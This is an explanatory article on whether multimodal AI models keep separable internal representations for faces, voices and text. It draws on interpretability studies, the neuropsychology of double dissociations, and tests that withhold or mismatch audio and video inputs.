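# Testing whether multimodal AI models have separable internal representations for face, voice and text

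## What the question means inside a multimodal model

A multimodal AI model is a neural network that accepts more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images, sound and text. A model that accepts all three is omni-modal. Given a video of someone talking, an omni-modal model can report who the person is, what they seem to feel and what they say. It can attempt the same from only a picture, an audio recording or a transcript. Researchers have begun to ask whether these abilities depend on separate parts of the network or on shared ones. They borrow much of their method from studies of patients who lost one ability to brain damage but kept others.

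Some researchers have a practical motive. Omni-modal models often give different answers when the same information arrives as sound and as a picture. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) examines this fault in the models' internal activity. Others, like AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, want a stand-in for the brain on which they can run experiments that would be costly or impossible in people. Good test scores are not enough for either purpose, because they don't show whether a model that recognises anger in both faces and voices uses related components for the two or brings them together only near the final choice of an answer. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets out to test the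 second possibility.

### A clip on its way through the model

For example, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, might be given a six-second clip in which a woman says, with some irritation, that the train leaves at nine. The model has a vision encoder with 32 layers, an audio encoder with 32 layers and a decoder with 36 layers. Each layer is a processing step that takes in a list of vectors (rows of numbers), mixes information between them through an operation called attention, transforms each vector separately, and outputs a list of the same length.

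Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model first processes pictures and sound separately. The vision encoder cuts each frame into patches 14 pixels square, turns each patch into a vector, and finally merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one. A still picture of 448 by 448 pixels therefore starts as 1,024 patches and ends as 256 vectors. Some of those vectors cover the woman's face, but no step in the design distinguishes them from the others. The model converts the soundtrack into a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands, and the audio encoder condenses this until each vector represents about 40 milliseconds, so six seconds of speech become 150 vectors.

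Each encoder finishes with a projection, a learned step that puts its output into the same vector space the decoder uses for words. If the user has typed a question about the clip, a tokenizer splits the question into word pieces and looks up a vector for each. The decoder then receives everything as one sequence. For video with sound, the sequence runs in two-second chunks, first the visual vectors for those two seconds and then the 50 or so audio vectors. From here on the same weights process a patch of cheek, a fraction of a vowel and the typed word "who", and attention can carry information from one to another. The decoder writes its answer one token at a time. (Qwen2.5-Omni also has a component that speaks the answer aloud, which matters little for recognition.)

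### Kinds of input and kinds of task

With a transcript, the clip offers three sources of evidence: a face, a voice and text. The user can ask about identity, emotion or speech content. Source and question vary independently, so they form a three-by-three grid.

| | Identity: who is it? | Emotion: what do they feel? | Speech content: what do they say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Face** | The features of a known person | A frown or a smile | Lip movements |
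| **Voice** | Pitch and timbre | Tone, rhythm, loudness | The spoken words |
| **Text** | A name, or a description of someone | Words that express a feeling | The typed words |

A model may divide its work by modality or by task, and disabling some of its units should have different effects in each case. Suppose a researcher disables the units that the model uses to recognise an angry face. If the model divides its work by modality, it should also have trouble telling whose face it is, but perform as well as before on voices. If it divides its work by task, it should still identify the face but have trouble recognising angry voices. The model may also have separate units for each combination of modality and task, in which case only its recognition of facial expressions should suffer.

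A model need not use one plan throughout, and at least one measurement suggests a mixture. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) describes experiments on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the larger version of the 3B model, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. A probe trained to recognize five emotions in one modality scored above the random baseline of 0.20 on each of the others, and a probe trained on sound scored 0.558 on text. So some of the information about emotion has the same form whatever the source. But the probe's score fell by 16.49 percentage points when it was moved between two collections of text, and by about 26 points more when the modality also changed.

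### Which separation the designers built in

Qwen2.5-Omni processes pictures and sound in separate encoders, so no test is needed to show that the two are separated at that stage. Damaging the vision encoder would change nothing in the audio encoder. The Qwen Team took the vision encoder from an earlier image-and-text model and initialised the audio encoder from the speech recogniser Whisper and the decoder from a text-only model. They first trained the two encoders separately while the decoder stayed fixed, then trained all the parts together.

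This makes some results less informative than they seem. AlKhamissi and colleagues built Topo-Omni by giving Qwen2.5-Omni-3B extra training that places units with similar responses near one another on a simulated sheet of cortex. They report that its vision encoder showed no preference for speech, even when video accompanied the sound, and they call this consistent with human auditory cortex. Although this would be a discovery in a human brain, the model's architecture makes it almost inevitable, provided that the test clips do not pair particular sounds with particular pictures.

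Two questions remain open. The first is what happens inside each encoder, such as whether faces and buildings occupy different units, or whether a speaker's voice and the words spoken do. The second is how much separation survives in the decoder, where vectors from all the inputs interact. At least some trace of the source survives there. Cho and Park examined three omni-modal models at the position where each produces its answer, and a probe could identify almost perfectly whether the evidence had arrived as sound or as an image.

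Separate encoders are also a design choice, though still a common one. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) keeps them for a much larger model. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a halfway arrangement, in which pictures and sound have their own entrances and exits but share the encoder layers in between. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 goes further. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), it has no vision or audio encoder at all, only light projections that feed raw patches and raw 40-millisecond slices of sound straight into the language model. (Its smaller siblings E2B and E4B keep both encoders.)

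Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that the modalities mostly do not mix in the early layers of such a model. They fed Gemma-4 12B the same 1,000 spoken sentences alongside different pictures and typed instructions, and compared the vectors for the sound. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same geometry, the score stayed well above 0.9 up to layer 12 of 48 and then declined. They also tested the model on questions that require both the picture and the recording, running text, image and sound separately through the early layers before joining them. Joining them as late as layer 12 left accuracy near its normal 40.4 percent. With later joins, accuracy fell, eventually to 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. A second encoder-free model, Inkling-Small, also held its accuracy until about layer 12, though it lost less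 afterwards.

So training can produce separation by modality even when the designers didn't build it in. But the same weights in those twelve layers process all three modalities, so whether this counts as "separate" depends on how the word is defined.

### Three senses of "separable"

Researchers call two representations separable in three senses. The representations may occupy different neurons, they may share neurons but lie along different directions in the joint activity of those neurons, or they may be causally independent, so that damaging one leaves the other intact. A result for one sense does not establish the same result for the others.

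In this literature, a neuron is one number inside a layer that a researcher can record or change, but studies differ in which numbers they use. Zhao and colleagues study numbers inside the part of each decoder layer that transforms each vector separately. AlKhamissi and colleagues study the coordinates of a layer's output after an additional learned transformation. Such a transformation recombines the old coordinates into new ones, so information that was spread over many units may end up in a few. Any claim about separate neurons therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

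Directions do not have this limitation. If a layer has *d* neurons, its activity at any moment is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed pattern of more and less activity across the neurons. A set of directions spans a subspace. Here is the smallest case in which two representations have separate directions without having separate neurons. Let a layer contain only neurons A and B. Let *f* measure how well a face matches some familiar person, let *v* measure how well a voice does, and suppose that training has produced

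A = *f* + *v*  and  B = *f* − *v*.

Each neuron changes by one whenever *f* or *v* changes by one, so neither neuron represents only the face or only the voice. Yet later layers can recover both quantities exactly, since *f* = (A + B)/2 and *v* = (A − B)/2. The face lies along the direction (1, 1) and the voice along (1, −1), which are at right angles. With *f* = 4 and *v* = 2, different kinds of damage have the following effects.

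| Intervention | A | B | Recovered *f* (face) | Recovered *v* (voice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Set neuron A to zero | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Set neuron B to zero | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove the face direction | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove the voice direction | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Silencing either neuron corrupts both readings, whereas removing a direction abolishes one reading and leaves the other unchanged. Neuron B rises with the face and falls with the voice, so a researcher who ranked neurons by how much more strongly they respond to faces than to voices would pick B. Silencing B would disturb the voice reading too, and the researcher might conclude that the model does not keep faces and voices apart, which is true of the neurons but not of the directions.

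Real networks seem closer to this example than to a system that stores each feature in its own place. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature, both in artificial networks and in brains. The idea that representations need not line up with neurons goes back at least to Geoffrey Hinton in 1981. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the field has therefore shifted its focus from single neurons towards directions and other low-dimensional structures. Researchers still use the word "feature" in different ways. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it can refer to a neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary of directions, or a component of a circuit, so two papers that both report separate features may be making different claims.

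Separation by direction also comes in degrees. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles. Suppose the little layer must also represent anger, and does so by adding to neuron A alone. Anger of strength 2 moves the activity from (6, 2) to (8, 2). The recovered face value rises from 4 to 5 and the voice value from 2 to 3, although neither the face nor the voice has changed its identity. Larger networks may have the same problem. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that are almost at right angles, and that this causes a little interference.

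Causal independence is a different claim because it concerns what the model does with a representation. Two representations can use separate neurons without being causally independent. For example, one group of neurons might detect that a face is present and pass its result to a second group that identifies the face. The groups share no neurons, but destroying the first would also ruin recognition.

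A model also may not use directions that are separate and readable. Cho and Park asked their three models each multiple-choice question twice, once with a recording and once with an image. In the activity at the answer position, they found three directions from which a probe could recover the model's choice, and two more that predicted whether the sound and image versions would get different answers. They then pushed the activity along each set. At the strongest setting, pushing along the answer directions changed between 83 and 100 percent of the answers. Pushing along the directions that predicted disagreement had no more effect than pushing along random ones. In an early layer, before the model had formed its answer, pushing along the answer directions changed at most 3 percent of answers. Damaging a representation can therefore look harmless because the researcher chose the wrong layer.

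In one positive case, AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the tenth of units in Topo-Omni's vision encoder that were most selective for faces. The model almost entirely stopped identifying faces as faces but largely kept its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. Their method combined two senses of "separable", because they pushed the chosen units, as a group, away from the pattern typical of faces instead of setting them to zero. The result therefore concerns a direction within a selected set of neurons. It also covers only the presence of a face, not whose face it is.

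### Modules in the stronger sense

Cognitive scientists have a stricter term, "module", for a separate part of the mind. Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, lists the features that the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave for a module in 1983, including speed, automatic operation and characteristic patterns of breakdown. Domain specificity and informational encapsulation matter most to the theory. A module is domain-specific because it can process only a narrow range of inputs, such as faces. It is encapsulated because, once it has begun to work on an input, it cannot use much of the information in the rest of the system. The vision encoder of Qwen2.5-Omni is highly encapsulated, since neither the soundtrack nor the user's question can reach it, but it handles pictures of every kind and so is not a face module. The early layers of Gemma-4 12B come close to encapsulation in practice but have no specialised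 parts. A group of face-selective neurons in a decoder might be specialised, but it would still have access to the voice, the caption and the question through attention. Damage experiments test specialisation much more directly than encapsulation, because units whose loss impairs only face processing may still have been using the rest of the picture.

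## Selective impairments in people and what may be inferred from them

Damage experiments on AI models take their logic from studies of people with selective impairments. *Cross-modal processing of voices and faces in developmental prosopagnosia and developmental phonagnosia* (Maguinness and von Kriegstein, 2017) describes one such person, TA, a five-year-old boy whose parents and teachers had seen him walk up to strangers and ask whether they were his father.

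TA had prosopagnosia, a severe difficulty in recognising people by their faces. Phonagnosia is the same difficulty with voices. Prosopagnosia can follow brain damage, typically towards the back and underside of the brain, but TA's was developmental, meaning it appeared without any injury. About 2.5 percent of people may have developmental prosopagnosia. Estimates for developmental phonagnosia range from 0.2 to 3.2 percent. The lower estimates may miss many cases, since someone who cannot recognise a voice can usually look at the face and may never notice the problem.

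### Faces, voices and names

When researchers test each ability alone, most people with developmental prosopagnosia recognise voices normally, and most people with developmental phonagnosia recognise faces normally. This fits the traditional theory that the brain processes faces and voices separately and combines the results only at a late stage, in a "person identity node".

Other results fit it less well. SO, a 35-year-old woman with prosopagnosia, listened for a particular voice in a series of voices. With the voices of people she met every day, she was right 69 percent of the time, against 99 percent for the controls. With strangers' voices she scored 71 percent against 86, a difference that was not statistically significant. She had no trouble with the words that either group of speakers said. Her problem with faces may have impaired her recognition of familiar voices in particular because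 people usually learn a familiar voice together with a face, and the memory of the face later helps them to recognise the voice.

An experiment that Maguinness and von Kriegstein review supports this explanation. Seventeen people with prosopagnosia and 17 controls learned some voices alongside the speaker's face and others alongside a picture of the speaker's occupation. They then had to recognise the voices alone. Having seen the face improved the controls' scores by 5.27 percent on average, but the prosopagnosic group did slightly worse (−1.81 percent). The two groups recognised the voices learned with occupation pictures about equally well.

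Brain recordings suggest that the interaction happens early. The fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, also responds to familiar voices, in one study as soon as 110 milliseconds after the voice began. Gainotti (2024), in *Human Recognition*, adds that seeing a famous person's face made it easier to recognise that person's voice later, whereas reading the name did not. In another experiment, however, people who learned faces together with voices or biographical facts recognised the faces no better afterwards. Gainotti suspects that the groups were too small and that the effect depends on long familiarity, which participants can't develop with people they first encounter in a laboratory.

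Recognition of names seems to be more separate from recognition of faces and voices than those two are from each other. Damage to the right side of the brain usually disturbs the feeling that a face or a voice is familiar, while damage to the left side usually disturbs that feeling for names. In people, face and voice recognition can fail separately, but they normally help each other. Something similar could happen in an omni-modal model that learned about people from video, so damage to its face units might lower its scores on voices even if it had separate units for voices.

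### Identity and expression

For decades the standard theory also held that the brain processes a face's identity separately from its expression. Psychologists based this on people with prosopagnosia who still recognised expressions, and on other patients who recognised people but misread their expressions. *The independence of expression and identity in face-processing* (Bate and Bennetts, 2015) re-examines both groups of cases and finds that many are weaker evidence than they seem.

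An influential 2005 review rejected almost all the early reports of people who had lost only the ability to recognize identity from faces. Many of those patients had trouble remembering faces or facts about people, and may have perceived faces normally. Later reports are better, such as that of patient FB, who had severe prosopagnosia after damage to the right side of her brain but scored normally on a test of expressions. The researchers who tested her suspected, however, that she relied on separate features of the face more than other people do. There is firmer evidence of unusual processing in twelve people with developmental prosopagnosia, who named expressions as accurately as other people. A further test showed that they did not combine the parts of a face into a whole in the normal way, whether they were judging identity or expression. A normal score on an expression test therefore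 does not show that someone processes expressions normally.

There are fewer reports of patients who lost only the ability to recognise expressions, and researchers did not always check whether these patients could still recognise people. Patient SM, who had damage to the amygdala, a deep brain structure important for emotion, seemed unable to recognise fear but able to recognise other emotions. Researchers later found that she made no use of the eyes in any expression, and fear is the expression that depends most on the eyes. Other patients who misread faces also misread emotion in voices, which suggests damage to a general emotion system, so these cases are weak evidence about face processing. One patient with damage to the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, had trouble recognising expressions, but also identity whenever the expression changed between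 pictures.

Some cases suggest that psychologists were wrong to treat identity and expression as the main division in face perception. Patient PS could classify most moving expressions normally but had trouble with many still ones. Patient HJA also did better with moving faces than still ones, both in naming expressions and in judging whether two faces belonged to the same person. The brain may therefore separate still faces from moving ones at least as clearly as it separates identity from expression.

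Bate and Bennetts still think that the newer cases support some independence between recognising identity and recognising expression, especially where brain scans accompany the test scores. The evidence is stronger for losing only identity recognition than for losing only expression recognition. They are cautious about developmental cases, because a brain that developed unusually may never have had the ordinary organisation that researchers hope to infer from them. Gainotti describes a newer theory in which the same face areas contribute to both tasks.

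### Single and double dissociation

The arguments so far have relied on inferring a system's parts from test scores. Suppose two patients and a healthy person take a face recognition test and a voice recognition test, with these results.

| | Faces (% correct) | Voices (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 95 | 95 |
| Patient A | 50 | 90 |
| Patient B | 90 | 50 |

Patient A alone shows a single dissociation, because the damage impaired one ability and largely spared the other. Patients A and B together show a double dissociation, because each has kept the ability the other has lost.

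A single dissociation may mean only that one task is harder than the other. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, point out that many people can walk but can hardly run. Running uses the same legs and lungs as walking but demands more of them. Patient A might likewise have mild damage to one system that recognises both faces and voices, if faces demand more of it. Psychologists call this pattern a resource artefact.

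Patient B seems to rule this out, since someone who struggles with the easier task should struggle even more with the harder one. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the argument to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced double dissociation in 1955 and said it was needed for "conclusive proof" that two functions are separate.

Comparing each patient's face score only with that patient's own voice score can make damage to a single system look like a double dissociation. If face recognition withstands mild damage and then collapses, while voice recognition declines steadily, a mildly injured patient might score 90 on faces and 70 on voices, and a severely injured one 10 and 30. The first does better on faces and the second does better on voices, but the second is worse than the first at both, and different amounts of damage to one system explain all four scores. To rule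 this out, researchers must compare the patients with each other on each task. Davies notes that each patient must do significantly better than the other on one of the two tasks, as A and B do in the crossed pattern in the table.

### Why one shared resource cannot produce a crossed pattern

Suppose that both tasks depend on a single resource and nothing else, and that having more of it never makes either score worse. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts that patients A and B have left. Let *F* be the function that turns an amount of the resource into a score on faces, and *V* the function for voices. The table gives

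*F*(*a*) = 50 and *F*(*b*) = 90,

*V*(*a*) = 90 and *V*(*b*) = 50.

Patient B did better than patient A on faces, and *F*(*b*) can exceed *F*(*a*) only if *b* is larger than *a*. But patient A did better on voices, which by the same reasoning requires *a* to be larger than *b*. These cannot both be true, so no single resource of this kind produces the scores in the table. This holds whatever the shapes of the two functions, even if one task is much harder than the other, or fails suddenly while the other declines slowly.

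The proof depends on the assumption that the two patients had the same system before their injuries. Psychologists mostly cannot check this, but a researcher working on an AI model can guarantee it by damaging two identical copies.

### Reversed association

The assumption that more of the resource never lowers a score is easier to doubt. A model might have a single setting for how much weight it gives pictures relative to sound, and raising it would improve the model's scores on faces and lower its scores on voices. If the setting is *r*, the face score is *r* and the voice score is 140 − *r*, then the face and voice scores are 50 and 90 when *r* is 50, and 90 and 50 when *r* is 90, so a single quantity can produce the crossed pattern.

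For this reason Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, ask for a stronger pattern, which they call a reversed association, in which the two scores rise together between one pair of conditions and move in opposite directions between another pair. A single quantity cannot produce this pattern if each score either always rises or always falls as the quantity increases, because the two scores would then either always move together or always move in opposite directions.

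The healthy person in the table completes the pattern. From patient A to the healthy person, the face score rises from 50 to 95 and the voice score from 90 to 95. From patient A to patient B, the face score rises and the voice score falls. Surprisingly, the evidence is stronger if the damage also slightly lowers the score on the spared task. If each patient had scored exactly 95 on that task, a single setting could still explain the results, with the healthy person in the middle of its range and a patient at each end. In tests of an AI model, an undamaged copy can serve as the healthy person.

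A reversed association shows that more than one process is at work, but it does not show that the processes are independent. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) prove this in *Beyond Existence* with a counterexample that corrects a claim by Dunn and Kirsner. Suppose a task's score is the sum of two processes, *p* and *q*, but *q* always equals −*p*², so the value of *p* completely determines the value of *q*. The score is then *p* − *p*², which rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and falls after that. If the score on a second task simply rises with *p*, the two scores first rise together, and then the first falls while the second keeps rising, which is a reversed association.

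### Two parts that both serve both tasks

It is tempting to go from "more than one part" to "one part for faces and another for voices". This does not follow. Suppose that a system has two parts, each with a capacity of 100, and that both tasks use both parts in different proportions:

faces = 0.8 × part 1 + 0.2 × part 2

voices = 0.2 × part 1 + 0.8 × part 2

Damage that reduces part 1 to 40 leaves a score of 52 on faces and 88 on voices. The same damage to part 2 reverses the two scores. These results nearly match those of patients A and B, although neither part is used for only one task.

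Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, found a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words in an artificial network that read words aloud by way of their meaning. Two patients with reading disorders had shown the same pattern. CAV read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones, while PW read 13 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones. An obvious explanation for the patients' results is that the brain handles the two kinds of word in different places.

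The network had learned 40 words. One set of connections led forward from the letters and produced a rough version of a word's meaning. A second set ran in a loop, from the units for meaning to a small group of "clean-up" units and back, and turned the rough version into the exact one. Every word used both sets, but concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so the loop could correct them more reliably. Davies reports that removing 20 percent of the forward connections severely impaired abstract words and did much less harm to concrete ones, while removing 70 percent of the connections in the loop impaired concrete words more. Someone who saw only the reading scores might have wrongly concluded that the network had separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

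### Random damage and misleading damage

The two kinds of damage in Plaut's network had opposite effects because of the network's design. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that chance can also produce opposite effects. They trained a network to produce the plurals of English nouns and the past tenses of English verbs, both regular and irregular. They then damaged it in 1,065 different ways, each time removing a random 3 percent of its connections. The scores on each kind of word varied widely, roughly in a bell curve. Some damaged networks did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, and others did the reverse. Two networks from opposite extremes form a double dissociation, even though the original network used the same connections for all the words.

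This matters because neurologists see many people with unremarkable symptoms but write papers about the striking exceptions. A later study by Plunkett and Bandelow, which Davies discusses, illustrates the effect of such selection. They made 13,720 damaged copies of a similar network, removing 1 percent of the connections each time. They counted an ability as spared if the network kept at least 95 percent of its original score, and as impaired if it kept at most half. By this standard, 126 copies had lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and one had done the opposite. Two copies picked at random would have about a 1.3 in a million chance of showing a double dissociation. But anyone who searched all the copies could pair that one exception with each of the 126.

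Chater and Ganis show that a double dissociation can also mislead when a system does have separate parts. They studied a simple electronic memory circuit with seven components called logic gates. In one mode the circuit repeats each signal as it arrives, and in the other it holds the last signal and ignores new ones. They worked out the effects of different faults in its wires and gates. Five faults abolished only repeating, nine abolished only holding, and 16 abolished both.

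In the real circuit, some gates control whether the incoming signal gets through, others form a loop that stores a value, and both repeating and holding need both groups. A psychologist who knew only these results would probably draw one module for repeating, another for holding and a switch that chooses between them. They would reject a more accurate diagram, with one part for controlling the input and another for storage, because damage to either part would seem certain to disturb both tasks.

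The circuit also violates the assumption, used in the proof about shared resources, that a single number can describe damage. A faulty gate may always give 0, always give 1 or pass on only one of its inputs, and these faults affect the two tasks very differently even when they are equally severe. How a system is damaged can therefore matter as much as where or how much. This applies to AI models too, since a researcher who disables a unit has to choose a value to replace its output.

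Damage early in learning further complicates the inference. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan (2002) trained one type of network on past tenses under two handicaps. One network lost 80 percent of its connections before training and later scored 75 percent on regular verbs and 22 percent on exceptions. The other was left intact, but the regular ending was often hidden from it during training to simulate a child who could not hear it well. It scored 38 percent on regular verbs and 97 percent on exceptions. The two networks showed opposite impairments, although only one had internal damage. This matters for developmental prosopagnosia and phonagnosia, where nobody knows how the system would otherwise have developed.

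### Do the counterexamples survive in larger networks?

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater objected that many of these effects come from the small size of the networks. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), they trained a network with only 16 hidden units, the units between input and output, to copy strings of eight binary digits. One string out of eight was an exception, in which the network had to flip the last three digits. Removing one hidden unit caused errors on 0.9 percent of the ordinary strings and 50 percent of the exceptions, while removing another caused errors on 50 percent of the ordinary strings and 25 percent of the exceptions. Each removal did more damage to a different kind of string, but this pattern depends on a few units with an unusually large influence.

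Larger networks behave differently, as Bullinaria (2005) explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. Each output unit adds up the signals from the hidden units. When there are few hidden units, a single signal can be larger than the total because other signals partly cancel it, so removing it changes the answer drastically. When there are many, each signal is usually a small share of the total, and the network gets gradually worse as units are removed. The double dissociations then give way to single ones, in which regular items survive damage better than irregular items because the network learns the regular items sooner and more securely. Bullinaria and Chater (1996) replied to a critic that double dissociations in fully distributed networks typically do not "scale-up".

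This requires a surprisingly large number of units, often tens or hundreds of times the minimum for the task. Today's AI models have far more units than any of these networks, but if a few units have an outsized influence on a model's answers, removing them could still produce the erratic effects seen in small networks.

Bullinaria also found an exception to his own rule. In a network with 100 hidden units, he made irregular items about 30 times as frequent in training as regular ones, so that the advantages of frequency and regularity roughly balanced. He could then produce a crossed pattern by choosing the right amounts of damage and comparing the removal of units with the removal of connections. This took careful tuning, but he points out that irregular words in real languages tend to be common, because rare ones drop out of use or become regular, so a similar balance could arise naturally.

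The scaling argument does not account for the results from Plaut's network, where damage to two different sets of connections produced the opposite effects. Bullinaria thinks the disagreement about this case is mostly over terminology. The forward connections and the clean-up loop do different jobs, and concrete and abstract words depend on them to different degrees. Whether that makes them modules depends on the definition, and he would prefer that everyone stop using the term. He is right that the double dissociation was evidence of a real difference between two parts of the network. But Plaut's objection to the usual conclusion, that each part serves one kind of word, still holds.

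### Dissociations as ordinary evidence

Davies thinks that both sides have argued too much about proof. No experiment in psychology logically guarantees the theory that explains its results, and he sees no reason to hold double dissociations to a higher standard. They are evidence, and researchers should ask how well each rival theory accounts for them. He thinks the artificial networks added serious competing explanations without discrediting the method.

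The case of patient KF fell short of proof but still changed minds, because the leading theory ruled it out. In the 1960s most psychologists believed that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. After a head injury, KF could repeat only the first of two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal. Tim Shallice, who later studied him, at first called this "theoretically impossible".

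Where no theory rules a result out, the comparison becomes a matter of degree. Davies uses Bayes' theorem to compare a theory with two separate routes and a theory with one:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (chance of the double dissociation with two routes ÷ chance with one route).

In Plunkett and Bandelow's experiment, the chance of a double dissociation in a network with one route was about 1.3 in a million. Finding the chance with two routes would require applying the same random damage to a two-route network. If that chance were 130 in a million, a double dissociation would multiply the odds in favour of two routes by 100. But if the other evidence had favoured one route by 1,000 to 1, one route would still be more likely, by 10 to 1. The lopsided count of 126 copies to one is also evidence against two routes, because separate routes should fail about equally often.

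The location of the damage can strengthen the case for separate systems. Teuber's original definition required the two patients to have injuries in different places, a condition that later psychologists dropped. Davies argues for taking this condition seriously again, and Plunkett and Bandelow agree that meeting it strengthens the evidence. If chance alone produced the opposite impairments, we would not expect damage in one place to impair faces repeatedly and damage in another to impair voices. A researcher can check this in an artificial network by repeating the damage at each place. A consistent result would count heavily against the explanation that Juola and Plunkett propose, but not against Plaut's, because the damage in his network was in different places and every word still used both places.

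## Tests from the outside: withheld inputs, conflicting inputs and clinical tests

Researchers can also look for selective impairments without damaging a model. They can withhold the sound or the picture, pair a picture with the wrong sound, or give the model a test written for patients. Outside researchers can use these methods even on commercial models such as Gemini and ChatGPT, whose internal units they cannot access.

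### Withholding the sound or the picture

Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, collected 658 short YouTube clips in which one visible thing makes one sound, such as a church bell ringing. They asked models multiple-choice questions about what kind of thing each clip showed and what kind of sound it contained. They then repeated the questions after silencing the soundtrack or turning every frame black.

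Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.90 percent of the picture questions correctly with the sound on and 97.23 percent with it off. Sound could hardly have helped a model that was already close to 100 percent, so the small difference is weak evidence that the model's vision works independently of its hearing. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, fell from 76.68 to 71.49 percent with the sound off.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more of the questions about sound correctly when the recording was silent (95.55 percent) than when it was audible (60.37 percent). The silent clips contained no bark, so the model must have inferred it from the picture of the dog. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B also made the reverse inference, answering 45.28 percent of the picture questions correctly when shown only black frames.

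Chen and colleagues then added "None of the above" to the answer choices, which is the right answer to a question about a black picture or a silent recording. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it for 3.04 percent of the black pictures and 1.06 percent of the silent recordings. A good score on questions about sound is therefore weak evidence that a model has processed any sound.

The apparent size of an impairment also depends on the form of the question. Chen and colleagues kept a clip only if Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, given black frames, answered yes when asked whether the sound was clearly audible. Yet when the same model had to pick the sound from a list, again with black frames, it was right only 33.74 percent of the time. Either the model says yes too readily or choosing from a list is much harder.

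### Why removing an input does not disable a representation

Withholding one input can produce the same scores for two models that are organised differently. One model could have separate units for a dog it sees and a dog it hears, while the other has a single set of units for dogs that either a picture or a bark can activate. Both would name the dog from the picture if a researcher silenced the clip, and from the bark if the researcher blacked out the frames. To tell the models apart, the researcher would have to disable the units that respond to the picture and check whether the model still recognises the bark.

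Removing an input leaves all of the model's units working, and other inputs can still activate them. Likewise, someone who shuts their eyes doesn't become prosopagnosic, and their fusiform face area can still respond to a familiar voice.

Silence and black frames are also inputs that the encoders turn into vectors, and a model may have been trained on few such vectors. PandaGPT, an older model, gave incoherent answers when Chen and colleagues showed it black frames and asked about the picture. A lower score can therefore mean that the model needed the missing input, or only that the blank replacement disrupted its answers. If the score does not fall, the remaining input was enough for the task, regardless of how the model represents that input.

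### Pairing a picture with the wrong sound

When two inputs conflict, it is harder for a model to guess one from the other. Chen and colleagues replaced each video clip's soundtrack with one from a different clip, so a church bell might appear with the sound of barking. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 95.28 percent of the picture questions correctly, but only 24.95 percent of the sound questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 94.11 percent on the picture questions and 4.04 percent on the sound questions.

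These scores show that the models usually favor the picture over the sound, but not why. The models might represent the sound poorly, or represent it well but let it have little influence on the answer. To test whether training could change this preference, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B further on about 13,000 matched and mismatched clips, in which the right answer always came from the input the question asked about. They trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after this training. In the last row, the clips have their own soundtracks, but a false caption precedes the question.

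| Clip | Picture questions: before | Picture questions: after | Sound questions: before | Sound questions: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68 | 94.68 | 46.60 | 88.14 |
| Sound removed | 71.49 | 95.30 | 54.39 | 16.17 |
| Frames black | 45.28 | 8.51 | 33.74 | 82.52 |
| Wrong sound | 58.72 | 94.37 | 25.16 | 79.79 |
| False caption | 37.81 | 91.88 | 11.98 | 28.63 |

The trained model mostly stopped inferring sounds from pictures and pictures from sounds, which is why some of its scores fell. The training may also have taught it to recognise these particular sounds better. But in a separate run that trained on only half of the sound classes, its score on mismatched clips from the other half rose from 24.6 to 55.1 percent, so it had probably represented much of the sound before this training.

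Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, searched inside Qwen2.5-Omni-3B for sound information missing from its answers. They asked the model to describe what it saw and heard in 500 clips, half with their own soundtrack and half with a different one. A second language model scored the descriptions against captions written by people. The descriptions of the sound averaged 60 percent for the matched clips and 23 percent for the mismatched ones. One clip showed a helicopter over a city while a baby cried on the soundtrack, and the model described the noise of the helicopter as "clear and distinct".

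Selvakumar and colleagues then read the vectors at the positions of the sound with the logit lens, which converts vectors from an earlier layer into words using the step that the model normally applies only after its last layer. In the last five layers, the vectors turned into words such as "drill", "engine" and the Chinese for "keyboard". The judging model found the right sounds among these words 61.4 percent of the time. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 23 percent, because a list of words only has to mention a sound, while a description has to describe it correctly. But in some cases the right sound was in the list and missing from the description, so the model had represented the sound without using it.

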